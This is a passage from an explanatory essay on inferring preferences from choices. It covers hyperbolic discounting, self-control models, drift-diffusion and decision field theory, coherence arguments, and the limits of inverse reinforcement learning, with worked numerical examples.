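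Suppose k is 1 per day, and someone can have $50 after D days or $100 five days after that. She prefers the $50 when:

50/(1 + D) > 100/(6 + D)

This simplifies to 200 > 50D, so she takes the $50 if it is less than four days away and waits for the $100 if it is further off. An exponential discounter never switches in this way. The one in the table takes 10% off a reward's value for each day of delay.

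| Days until the $50 | Hyperbolic: $50 | Hyperbolic: $100 | Exponential: $50 | Exponential: $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 59.0 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 32.8 | 38.7 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 17.4 | 20.6 |

For the exponential discounter, the $100 is always worth 2 × 0.9⁵ = 1.18 times as much as the $50. If she took more than about 13% off per day, she would always choose the $50 instead. Either way, she would never change her mind just because time had passed. (A k of 1 per day halves a reward's value after a single day. Most people discount money far less steeply, but a smaller k can produce the same kind of switch.)

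Whether the hyperbolic discounter has stable preferences depends on how we describe the options. Her ranking of "$50 on Friday" and "$100 next Wednesday" reverses as Friday approaches, which violates the stability condition. But her ranking of "$50 today" and "$100 in five days" is always the same, and so is the formula that produces it. An observer who knows k can predict every choice she makes, but he also needs to know what day it is to say which of the two sums she prefers.

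The economist Robert Strotz noted in 1955 that someone who foresees such a switch has a reason to restrict her later choices. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, reply that foreseeing it is not enough. Suppose that at three in the afternoon a man prefers fish for dinner, but by dinner time he always prefers meat. If he shops at three, it isn't obvious that he should buy fish. Now suppose he always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. Phoning in his order at three would be sensible, because he regards the hungry preference as a mistake. Commitment makes sense only if the person thinks the earlier preference is the right one, and the discount curve alone does not imply that.

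### Bargaining with one's later choices

The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a person as a succession of motives, each strongest for a time. When the $50 is still far off, the wish for the $100 is strongest. In the last four days before the $50 is due, the wish for the $50 takes over. Ainslie calls the interaction between these motives bargaining. The person predicts her own behaviour, and the prediction changes what she does, without any literal negotiation inside her.

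Suppose she faces the same choice every ten days, and the first $50 is two days away. In the first choice, the present value of the $50 is 4.2 units higher than that of waiting. The next four choices are far enough off that waiting has the higher present value, by 1.7, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.9 units, a total of 5.1. If she believes she will make all five choices the same way, she should therefore wait every time. An exponential discounter would gain nothing from grouping her choices, because the same option is worth more to her in every choice.

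But if she expects to give in on the later occasions whatever she does now, waiting gets her only the first $100, and she takes the $50. She might start by expecting to hold out, give in once, and conclude that she is the kind of person who gives in. She then loses her reason for waiting next time. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Ainslie (2012), in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, accepts that on this theory we cannot predict a unique preference from a person's prior incentives. Two people with the same discount curve and the same opportunities might settle into opposite habits.

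The theory works without a separate faculty of will, but only if distant rewards keep some of their value. Many economists use a simpler formula, in which any delay at all reduces a reward's value by a fixed fraction and further delay reduces it exponentially. Ainslie objects that hyperbolic curves fall more slowly at long delays, and that these long tails make it worthwhile to consider one's future choices as a group.

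Even with hyperbolic curves, the bargain can easily fail when the temptation is close. If the first $50 is available immediately, it is worth 33 units more than the $100, and the person in the example would have to consider more than a thousand later choices to make up the difference. She would do better to decide several days in advance.

### A planner and a series of doers

Shefrin and Thaler think that self-control requires a conflict at a single moment as well as preferences that change over time. They model a person as an organisation with one planner and a separate doer for each period. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about immediate satisfaction, while the planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers. The planner and doers are utility functions, so the model doesn't imply that a head contains several people. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences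 (2017) listed the model among its reasons for awarding Thaler the economics prize.

Suppose someone has $300 to last three days. Spending c dollars in a day gives that day's doer √c units of satisfaction, and the planner wants the highest total. The best plan is to spend $100 a day, which gives 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 units. Left alone, the first day's doer spends all $300, which gives √300, or about 17.

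The planner can prevent this in two ways. It can limit what the doer is able to spend, for example with an account that pays out $100 a day, which achieves the full 30 units of satisfaction. Or it can make spending less enjoyable, for example through guilt. Suppose guilt takes away 0.05 units of satisfaction per dollar. The doer's satisfaction is then √c − 0.05c, which is highest at $100, so the doer spends $100 but gets only 5 units from it instead of 10. If the second doer needs the same guilt and the third needs none, because there is nobody left to save for, the total is 5 + 5 + 10 = 20. This is better than no control but a third less than the spending limit achieves.

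Rules have drawbacks too. They are hard to write for situations one can't foresee, and outside help with enforcing them may be expensive. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who hires a loan officer. The owner might both interview applicants and use a scoring formula, because interviews reveal things the formula misses. But she may make the officer rely on the formula alone, because he does not share her interest in the bank's profits.

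Their theory explains some choices that seem wasteful. People put money into Christmas clubs, savings schemes that paid no interest for many years. Many students refused subsidised loans at 3%, although they could have made a sure profit by putting the money in a savings account. A person with a single stable preference for more money would not make these choices, but a planner worried about what the doers would do with the cash might make them.

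No single ranking explains this person's behaviour. The planner's ranking describes how she would like to live, and each doer's ranking describes what it would do with unlimited access to the money. Her actual spending depends on both, and on which rules are available.

### One ranking of menus

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for keeping psychology out of economics, explain the same habits without dividing the person into separate selves or changing her preferences. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001), an agent first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it. Her ranking of menus is complete and transitive, and she can prefer a menu that leaves out an item even if she would never order it.

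Each item x has a commitment value u(x), which is what it is worth to her when it is the only item available, and a temptation value v(x), which measures how strongly it tempts her. She picks the item with the highest u + v. The value of a menu is:

U(menu) = highest (u + v) on the menu − highest v on the menu

In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, the agent chooses a restaurant in the morning and craves a hamburger at lunchtime. Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 1, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 5.

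| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Both | 11 (vegetarian dish) | 5 (hamburger) | 6 |
| Hamburger only | 9 | 5 | 4 |

With both on the menu, she eats the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger lowers her utility by 5 − 1 = 4 units. She would therefore rather go to a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers, even though she would eat the same meal at either. If the hamburger's temptation value rose to 9, its u + v would be 13 and she would eat it. The menu with both would then be worth 13 − 9 = 4, the same as the hamburger alone.

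Her lunch orders always maximise u + v, so taken alone they fit an ordinary preference ordering. The conflict appears only when she chooses where to eat.

Gul and Pesendorfer's model makes some judgements of welfare easier. If a person's morning and lunchtime selves have different preferences, removing the hamburger helps one and may hurt the other. In the model, she is simply better off without it. But this conclusion assumes that her ranking of menus is the one that counts, and she makes that ranking in the morning, when she isn't hungry. The model keeps her preferences stable by ranking menus instead of meals, much as economists can keep the tea drinker's preferences stable by ranking drinks together with their circumstances.

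The model also requires the value of two menus combined to lie between their separate values. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that this excludes temptations that build up, such as when someone can resist one dessert but finds resisting three exhausting. The requirement also excludes people who want to keep their options open because they don't yet know what they will feel like eating.

### What separates these accounts

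A person's ranking of menus can rule out some of these theories, although her choices between cake and fruit cannot distinguish them. If she thinks in advance that fruit is better than cake, three rankings of the menus are especially informative.

| Ranking of menus | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Fruit only = both > cake only | Cake does not tempt her |
| Fruit only > both = cake only | She expects to eat the cake if it is there |
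| Fruit only > both > cake only | She expects to resist the cake, at some cost |

The second ranking fits both a change of preference and an overwhelming temptation. The third fits Gul and Pesendorfer's model but not the standard models of changing preferences, in which having cake available makes no difference if it isn't eaten.

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, studied temptation in a laboratory. People were paid to do a tedious attention task and could be tempted to give up some of the money to read a sensational story about another person in the room. Before the task, they ranked three arrangements: having no access to the story, having a choice, and having the story for certain. Between 23% and 36%, depending on how strictly Toussaert classified them, ranked no access first, the choice second and the certain story last. Only 2.5% ranked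 no access first and the other two equally.

Toussaert made the result more convincing by randomly deciding which arrangement each person got, so some people who had wanted no access had to face the choice anyway. Only one person with the third ranking read the story, compared with over 20% of the others.

Uncertainty about giving in could also produce this ranking. Someone who thinks she has a 30% chance of giving in would rank having the choice second of the three arrangements, even if resisting took no effort. Toussaert therefore asked people what they expected to do, and nearly all of those with the third ranking expected to resist. People who had access to the story also did worse at the task, which suggests that resisting took some effort.

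This is good evidence against the view that people restrict their options only when they expect to give in. It doesn't distinguish Gul and Pesendorfer's model from the planner-doer model, because a planner who relies on guilt would also prefer to remove the story.

Outside the laboratory, people who commit themselves may not be doing it for self-control. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 gym members contracts that could cost them money but never earn them any. Many took contracts that penalised them for going too rarely. About half of these people also took contracts that penalised them for going too often, which is hard to explain as a way to resist the temptation to skip the gym. Taking a contract had little connection with measures of how much people's preferences shifted over time, and demand fell when people learned more about their own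 inconsistency. Some may have misunderstood the contracts or wanted to seem cooperative. Choosing to commit is therefore weak evidence of inner conflict unless we also know what the person expects to do without the commitment.

Ainslie's theory predicts that people will wait for a larger reward more often when they choose for several occasions at once. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found this with students in 2001. In 2003, Ainslie and John Monterosso found that rats also waited more often for a larger amount of sugar water when one choice settled three deliveries. The rats' behaviour supports the hyperbolic curve, since grouping choices would not make an exponential discounter more likely to wait. But it does not show that people restrain themselves by treating each choice as a precedent. Testing that would require changing what people believe about how one lapse affects the next.

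### Gathering evidence until it is enough

Motives can also change strength during the few seconds of a single decision. The most widely used model of this process is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 to explain how people recognise remembered items. Psychologists and economists have since applied it to preferences.

Imagine the café customer at the counter, deciding between tea and coffee. The model tracks a single number, the balance of evidence for tea over coffee, which starts at zero. At each moment, the balance moves by a steady amount, called the drift, plus a random amount of noise. The drift is positive if tea is worth more to her. She orders tea if the balance reaches an upper threshold, a, and coffee if it reaches a lower threshold, −a. With drift v and noise s, the probability that she orders tea is:

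P(tea) = 1/(1 + exp(−2va/s²))

This has the same shape as the logit formula for two options. But the drift-diffusion model also predicts how long she takes. Her average decision time is:

T = (a/v) × (2P(tea) − 1)

These two formulas help distinguish a mild preference from a strong one when a customer orders tea 60% of the time. In the table below, the noise is 1 and times are in seconds.

| Customer | Drift towards tea | Threshold | Orders tea | Average decision time |
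|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference, careful | 0.1 | 2 | 60% | 3.9 |
| Strong preference, hasty | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.25 |
| Strong preference, careful | 0.4 | 2 | 83% | 3.3 |

The first two customers order tea equally often, but the second has four times the drift of the first. An observer who times them can tell that the second likes tea more than her orders suggest and often picks coffee because she decides too quickly. If she took more time to think, she would order as the third customer does.

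He learns much less from one slow decision. The customer may be close to indifferent, unusually careful or distracted by her phone, and she spends part of any response time reading the menu and speaking. To separate these causes, he needs many decisions, preferably some easy and some hard. And he can measure drift only relative to the noise.

The model described so far has a fixed drift, so the customer still has one underlying preference. In 2010, Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel found that the drift depends on where people look. They had 39 students rate snack foods and then choose between two of them 100 times while a camera tracked their eyes. The model that best fitted the data gave full weight to the snack a student was looking at but only 30% weight to the other.

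Suppose a student rates crisps at 6 and chocolate at 4. The evidence moves towards the crisps at a rate proportional to 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.8 while she looks at them, and towards the chocolate at a rate proportional to 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 2.2 while she looks at it. If she divides her time equally, she will usually choose the crisps. If she spends more than about 69% of the time looking at the chocolate, she will usually choose the chocolate, although she rated it lower.

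People might also look longer at whatever they are already inclined to choose. In an earlier experiment, Armel, Aurélie Beaumel and Rangel tested whether looking has an effect of its own by showing people two foods in turn, one for longer than the other. People were 6 to 11% more likely to choose an appealing food when they saw it for longer, and about 7% less likely to choose an unappealing one. Attention seems to amplify whatever people feel about a food rather than simply make them like it more. The effects are fairly small, so a shop display could probably change a close decision but not persuade many people to buy something they dislike.

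### Attention that moves between attributes

Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, applies the same idea to the attributes of options. At each moment, a person choosing a flat compares the options on one attribute, such as size. A moment later she may compare them on the journey to work. Her attention moves at random, though she may spend more time on some attributes than on others. She adds up these comparisons until one option's total reaches a threshold, and then she chooses that option. The weights in the car example correspond to the share of time that each attribute gets, so in any one decision they vary by chance.

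Robert Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend extended the theory in 2001 to explain two ways in which a third option changes people's choices between two others, A and B. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes people more likely to choose A. For example, when Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people $6 or an elegant pen in a 1992 study, 36% took the pen. When they added a less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46%.

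Suppose someone is choosing between flat A, which is large but far from work, and flat B, which is small but close. Flat C is as far away as A and smaller.

| | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Closeness to work | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Compared with the average of the others, on size | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Compared with the average of the others, on closeness | −1 | +2 | −1 |
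| Average, with equal attention to both | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.5 |

The comparisons alone leave A and B tied. A's advantage comes from a second part of the theory, in which similar options inhibit each other. An option with a positive score lowers the scores of options like it, and an option with a negative score raises them. A is similar to C, so C's negative score raises A's score, but B is too different from C to benefit.

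Suppose that at each step an option keeps 80% of its previous score, gains its average from the table, and loses 10% of the previous score of any similar option. After one step, A and B both have 0.25 and C has −0.5. At the second step, B gets 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.45, while A gets 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, because subtracting 10% of C's negative score raises A's. After a third step, A leads by 0.74 to 0.61. These are averages, and actual scores fluctuate as attention moves, but A is now more likely to reach the threshold first.

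In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when it falls between two others. Simonson and Tversky asked one group to choose between cameras costing about $170 and $240, and the group split evenly. A second group could also choose a third camera, for about $470.

| | $170 camera | $240 camera | $470 camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 50% | 50% | not offered |
| Second group | 22% | 57% | 21% |

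Among people who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the share choosing the $240 one rose from 50% to 72% when a more expensive third camera was available. If each person had a fixed ranking of the cameras, this could have happened only if the third camera drew far more people from the cheapest camera than from the $240 one, even though the $240 one is more similar to it.

Decision field theory explains this with the same inhibition. The middle camera is similar to each of the other two, but they are not similar to each other. If a passing thought favours the middle camera, its score rises and the other two fall, so it leads alone. If a passing thought counts against it, the other two both rise and divide the choices between them. The middle camera is therefore chosen more often than either of the others.

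The attraction effect is a serious problem for random utility models. If each option's value and disturbance do not depend on the menu, adding an option cannot increase the share of people who choose the elegant pen. The same is true if people draw a complete ordering at random each time, since any ordering that puts the elegant pen first among three options also puts it first among the original two. So unless the rise from 36% to 46% was due to chance, the values, disturbances or orderings must depend on the menu. Many later experiments have found the same effect. But in 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it often disappeared when people saw pictures of the options or tasted them instead of reading numbers, so it may be less common in shops than in laboratories.

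If people were drawn to A because they were in a hurry and took a shortcut, the effects should shrink when they have longer to think. Decision field theory predicts that the effects will grow, because inhibition takes time to build up. In 2012, Jonathan Pettibone varied the time limit and found that both effects grew as people had more time. This doesn't confirm every detail of the theory. Marius Usher and James McClelland objected that a brain cell cannot fire at a negative rate, so a bad option should not be able to boost its neighbour. They explain both effects by supposing that people give more weight to an option's disadvantages than to its advantages. This favours A over B when C is present, and it favours options with no large disadvantage.

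### Preferences that lie dormant

These models describe attention over a few seconds, among options already in view. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez has proposed in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong that attention also determines which of a person's lasting preferences affect her at all. The proposal is speculative and untested.

Vazquez Nuñez imagines a man called Bob, who thinks of himself as a good family member and as a vegan. Most of the time, he isn't thinking about either preference. Being a vegan affects what he buys each day, but being a good family member hardly matters until he visits home. When his family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner, he has to act against one preference or the other.

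The losing preference can still affect what Bob does later. If he eats the chicken, he may feel guilty and donate to an animal charity. If he refuses it, he may be especially warm to his family for the rest of the visit. Or he may decide that his family is disappointing anyway, which weakens his preference for pleasing them. Vazquez Nuñez therefore describes preferences as competing for Bob's attention, with those that come to mind most often influencing him most. On this view, his choice at dinner is poor evidence of what he will do next, because guilt may lead him to act on the preference he overrode.

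A preference here is something like an idea that survives because it keeps getting attention, as a catchy song does. Taken literally, this means preferences have aims of their own, but Bob's behaviour can be explained without that assumption. He could compensate for a neglected commitment because he feels guilty.

Vazquez Nuñez also suggests that this kind of inconsistency is useful. People can judge whether they have met their goals only from evidence, so they can be tempted to improve the evidence instead of meeting the goals. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, an earlier post in the series, gives the example of someone who wants to be successful. She avoids applying to a prestigious university and tells herself that its courses are not very interesting, because a rejection would count against her idea of herself.

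Suppose she has a 30% chance of getting in, and an easier university will certainly take her. A place at the first is worth 10 to her and a place at the second is worth 3. Applying to both gives her 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 on average, compared with 3 for applying only to the easier one. But if a rejection lowers her opinion of herself by 5, applying to both feels worth only 5.1 − 0.7 × 5 = 1.6. So she applies only to the easier university, which protects her sense of success but worsens her actual prospects.

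*Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* (Vazquez Nuñez, 2026) gives the applicant, now called Alice, a second goal. She also wants to believe that her friend thinks she is successful, and her friend would look down on her for not trying. If she sometimes acts on each goal, she will sometimes apply. Her inconsistency hedges against the chance that her favourite measure of success is a bad one. Vazquez Nuñez presents this as an addition to active inference, which treats preferences as a kind of expectation, and thinks that theory has trouble explaining why people are unsure of what they want.

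One reader of the post objected that people fool themselves a great deal, and that when they don't, it is because they care about the real thing and not just the evidence for it. Vazquez Nuñez agreed that self-deception is normal and said the puzzle is why people don't carry it far enough to die of it. Another reader asked whether two goals could not be combined into a single utility function.

The example has a weakness. Alice applies because her friend's opinion is harder to manipulate than her own, but a consistent agent who gave her friend's opinion enough weight would also apply every time. The conflict helps only if Alice cannot tell in advance which measure is more reliable. It can also do harm, since a second goal that was easier to appear to meet would give her another way to fool herself. Researchers could test the proposal by comparing how often people who judge themselves by one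 standard and people who judge themselves by several avoid tests they might fail. If both groups avoided them equally often, inconsistency would not be providing the protection that Vazquez Nuñez suggests.

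## What choices alone cannot show about preferences

If an observer puts no limits on what an agent might want, they can find a preference that fits everything it does. They can also find a set of competing motives that fits, if they allow any number of motives. The observer therefore can't tell from a record of choices whether the agent has one preference or several motives unless they restrict both descriptions. The record also doesn't show how good the agent is at getting what it wants, which matters to anyone who hopes to help it.

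### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for fitting a single preference. Call everything that has happened up to the moment of a choice its history, h. For every history and every possible action a, set:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 if it would not

The agent scores 1 at every step. Any other behaviour would score less, so the agent maximises U perfectly, whatever it does.

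U fits all thirty of the café customer's past orders, but it can't predict her next one because an observer has to know what she does before he can write U down. A ranking that includes the date also fits her past orders without predicting the next one.

Shah applies the recipe to a robot that twitches constantly and to an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise a utility function, and nobody can exploit either, but it would be odd to say the robot prefers twitching.

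The recipe works because it treats whole histories as outcomes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline to fly her to Paris and then pays it to fly her home. If outcomes are snapshots of where she is and how much money she has, the airline has money-pumped her, because she is back where she started with less money. A history also includes the trip she paid for. Limiting outcomes to snapshots would let utility theory rule out more behaviour, but Shah points out that snapshots leave out some of what we care about, and that an agent need not care only about snapshots.

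Shah argues that an AI system's looking to us like a maximiser of expected utility does not show that it pursues goals, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. He was answering the argument that a very intelligent system would look like such a maximiser, since it would not waste resources in ways we could detect, and that it would therefore pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. He would expect goals from a system that computes with an explicit utility function, since such a function must be fairly simple, but we would have to look inside the system to learn that it has one.

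### A goal that fails in a new room

Attributing a more ordinary goal to an agent does yield predictions, and they can be wrong. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Alexander, 2011) describes a robot that rolls forward, sweeps a camera around, and fires a laser at any part of the scene where the image's blue value passes a threshold. Someone who watched it in normal surroundings would conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue things.

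Alexander then adds a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object into the room, and later a camera lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue.

| Situation | What it would do if it wanted to get rid of blue things | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A blue object is in view | Fire at the object | Fires at the object |
| A projector casts a blue hologram | Destroy the projector | Fires through the hologram, every time |
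| Somebody approaches with the lens | Resist | Carries on as before |
| A yellow object is in view through the lens | Leave it alone | Fires at the object |

Intelligence alone would not change this. Suppose the robot had a separate module that understood holograms and lenses but could not affect the laser. The module might be horrified to find itself shooting yellow things, but the robot would keep shooting them.

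An observer could revise the goal to fit the robot's behaviour. Perhaps the robot wants to minimise whatever its current visual system registers as blue, with an exception for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means fitting a line so closely to the known points that it fails to predict the next one. The revised goal fails in the same way, because a robot that wanted its camera to register less blue could cover the lens, and this robot never will.

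Alexander concludes that the robot isn't maximising anything, but executing a program, and that the goal belonged to whoever built it. We can accept this because he has told us the whole program. We know much less about what produces a person's behaviour, so a failed prediction may show only that we guessed the wrong goal. People also usually pass Guala's test of responding to costs, whereas the robot fails it because nothing in its program would make it fire less if each shot became more expensive.

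### Whether incoherence corrects itself

Grace accepts that some utility function fits any behaviour, but she still thinks coherence is relevant to what agents do. Whether an agent is coherent depends on the motives it actually has, even if an observer could invent better ones for it. She compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting there. The others are arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will let the other drive. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably move once the argument is over.

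In her main example, a software assistant agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 for less than she could have had for $5. The assistant may like talking to gym salespeople, in which case it has made no mistake. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and to keep her money, and weighs these motives differently in each comparison, then it has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it. More coherent rivals may also drive it out of the market.

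Grace thinks that such an agent would usually end up as a less conflicted version of itself. If it is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on about twelve than to come to want an exact sequence of trades. She also expects it to pursue its goals more effectively, just as a company does better with one chief executive than with three who take turns and reverse each other's policies.

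This pressure may often be weak. The assistant wastes $52 a year, so its owner is better off leaving the fault alone if finding and fixing it would cost more than that. Echenique and colleagues found that most inconsistencies in a panel of food purchases were worth little money, which suggests that shoppers rarely have much to gain by correcting them. Preference reversals largely disappeared in markets that penalised them harshly, which supports Grace's view that incentives can make choices more coherent. But most people don't make their decisions in markets like those.

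Grace herself mentions a kind of incoherence that has survived, the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each, so the independence axiom requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too. When Slovic and Tversky gave participants an argument for one of the answers in 1974, some changed their minds. But Grace concedes that humans have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that we don't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is.

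We could not predict what an agent will prefer just from knowing that it will become coherent. A car buyer who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X can break the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences, and each reversal leaves a different car as her first choice. To predict which she will reverse, we need to know which of her motives is strongest. Grace's reply therefore works only for someone who already knows something about the agent besides its choices.

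### Enough orderings for any set of choices

Descriptions with several motives can also fit any pattern of choices. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) consider an agent that picks exactly one option from every possible menu, and economists call the full list of its picks a choice function. They ask how many preference orderings are needed to explain the picks if each pick only has to be the best on its menu according to one of the orderings. With n options, n − 1 orderings are enough whatever the agent picks.

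Suppose the café customer chooses between tea, coffee and water. Her choices from pairs form a cycle, and she orders tea when all three are available. Two orderings explain everything:

| Menu | She orders | Ordering that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | Tea | Tea, coffee, water |
| Coffee, water | Coffee | Tea, coffee, water |
| Tea, water | Water | Water, coffee, tea |
| Tea, coffee, water | Tea | Tea, coffee, water |

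We can build such a list for any agent by starting with an option it does not pick from the full menu, such as coffee here. We then write one ordering for each of the other options, with that option first and coffee second. If the agent picks tea or water from some menu, the ordering with that drink first explains the choice. If it picks coffee, at least one drink must be missing, because it doesn't pick coffee from the full menu. The ordering that puts the missing drink first explains this choice, since coffee is the highest-ranked drink left.

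With three options, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions, each specifying one choice from every pair and one from the full set. Only six of them fit a single ordering, but each of the 24 fits some pair of orderings if either ordering can decide each choice. The claim that a person has two motives, and that one or the other decides each time, therefore fits any choices she could make between three drinks, even random ones.

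The claim that a few orderings fit someone's choices is more informative when there are many options. Kalai and colleagues prove that, as the number of options n grows, the share of choice functions that fit fewer than n − 1 orderings falls towards zero. Choices among twenty drinks that fit two orderings are therefore unusual, and it makes sense to look for two motives behind them.

In some cases, the orderings also fit a sensible explanation of the choices. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. He may think that a kitchen able to cook frog's legs can be trusted with a steak. One ordering applies to menus with frog's legs and the other to menus without them. Kalai and colleagues admit that this explanation is attractive partly because it is easy to say when each ordering applies,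 a consideration their count of orderings ignores.

Counting orderings can mislead in both directions. Suppose someone always takes the most generous option unless it costs her more than $20, and otherwise does what is best for herself. If she can give $10 or nothing, she gives $10. If she can also give $50, she gives nothing, because the most generous option now costs more than $20. Explaining her choices takes two orderings, one generous and one selfish.

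Suppose a woman deciding how much money to give away thinks small gifts are pointless. She chooses the largest gift available if it is at least $20, and otherwise keeps as much as she can. She has a generous motive and a selfish one, but if the possible gifts are $50, $30, $10 and nothing, her choices fit the single ordering $50, $30, nothing, $10. An observer who infers the number of motives from the number of orderings needed to explain her choices would miss one.

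He can also find too many. Suppose a diner always orders the second-cheapest wine, perhaps because he thinks the cheapest is undrinkable. On menus drawn from wines at $10, $20, $30 and $40, his choices need two orderings, and these two will do:

- $20, $10, $40, $30
- $30, $40, $10, $20

Neither ordering describes anything he wants. The number of orderings required is the base-2 logarithm of the number of wines, rounded up, so he would need four for sixteen wines, even though his rule stays the same however long the list is.

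Kalai and colleagues' method explains an agent's choices with several preference orderings, but it works poorly for agents who balance their motives. For example, a voter might place candidates from left to right and pick the one in the middle. With 100 candidates, explaining her choices takes more than 40 orderings. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed motives might explain her choices better, if she tries to balance them each time. Their method can't represent this balancing because only one ordering decides each choice.

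Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that even a complete theory of how an agent's competing motives, or "selves", combine to reach a decision typically has no testable implications unless we also limit the number of selves. The more often the agent's choices violate context independence, the more selves the theory may need to explain them, and without a limit the observer can keep adding more.

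The car buyer who adds up dollar values is an exception. She has one ordering however many criteria she uses, so a cycle in her choices would refute that description of her even if we put no limit on her motives. But a rule this strict cannot explain the violations of context independence that lead people to propose several selves.

### Preferences and competence together

So far, the observer has assumed that the agent acts successfully on whatever it wants. People often fail to, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much harder this makes it to infer their preferences. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers what someone is trying to achieve from her behaviour.

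One model divides an agent into a reward and a planner. The reward, R, gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward into a policy, π, which is a complete list of what the agent would do in every situation. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward fit the agent if p(R) = π.

Take the café customer, who orders tea when rested and coffee when tired. All of these pairs fit her perfectly:

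| Description | Reward when rested | Reward when tired | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea 0, coffee 1 | Picks the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Tea 0, coffee −1 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | Both 0 | Both 0 | Orders tea when rested and coffee when tired, whatever the rewards |
| Tea lover who gives in when tired | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Picks the highest when rested and the lowest when tired |
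| Coffee lover who gives in when rested | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Picks the lowest when rested and the highest when tired |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate, and each can describe any agent. The fully rational pair rewards whatever the agent does, much like Shah's utility function. The anti-rational pair reverses both that reward and the planner. This leaves behavior unchanged, because someone whose wants are reversed and who always does what she wants least acts the same way as before.

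We can also use the indifferent planner to prove their first theorem, that every reward is compatible with every policy. This planner ignores the reward, so the customer will order the same drinks whatever numbers replace the zeros in the table, including numbers that mean she loves both drinks or hates both.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. The problem is also worse than the familiar ones in utility theory. Doubling all her rewards, for example, doesn't matter because her ranking stays the same. But the tea lover and the coffee lover have opposite rankings, so a friend who wants to bring her a drink has to choose between them.

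The friend might look for a safe compromise. Suppose one drink is worth 1 to her and the other −1, and he doesn't know which is which. If he brings the wrong one, she is 2 worse off than she could have been. If he tosses a coin each time, she is 1 worse off on average, whichever drink she prefers. He can't guarantee a smaller average loss without learning what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result, which Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever someone does on behalf of an agent whose reward is completely unknown, some possible reward makes the loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

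### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward. Describing the agent as a tea lover who gives in when tired seems more natural than describing it as having no wants and a fixed list of orders, so we might hope that the first description is also shorter.

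Suppose the shortest program for everything the customer would do is 10,000 bits long, and each simple extra instruction takes 50 bits. Any program for a planner and reward that fit her becomes a program for her behaviour once we add the instruction "apply the planner to the reward", so no fitting pair can take fewer than 9,950 bits. The indifferent pair needs only the program for her behaviour and an instruction to ignore the reward. It therefore takes at most 10,050 bits, within 100 bits of the shortest possible pair. The same reasoning applies to the fully rational and anti-rational pairs.

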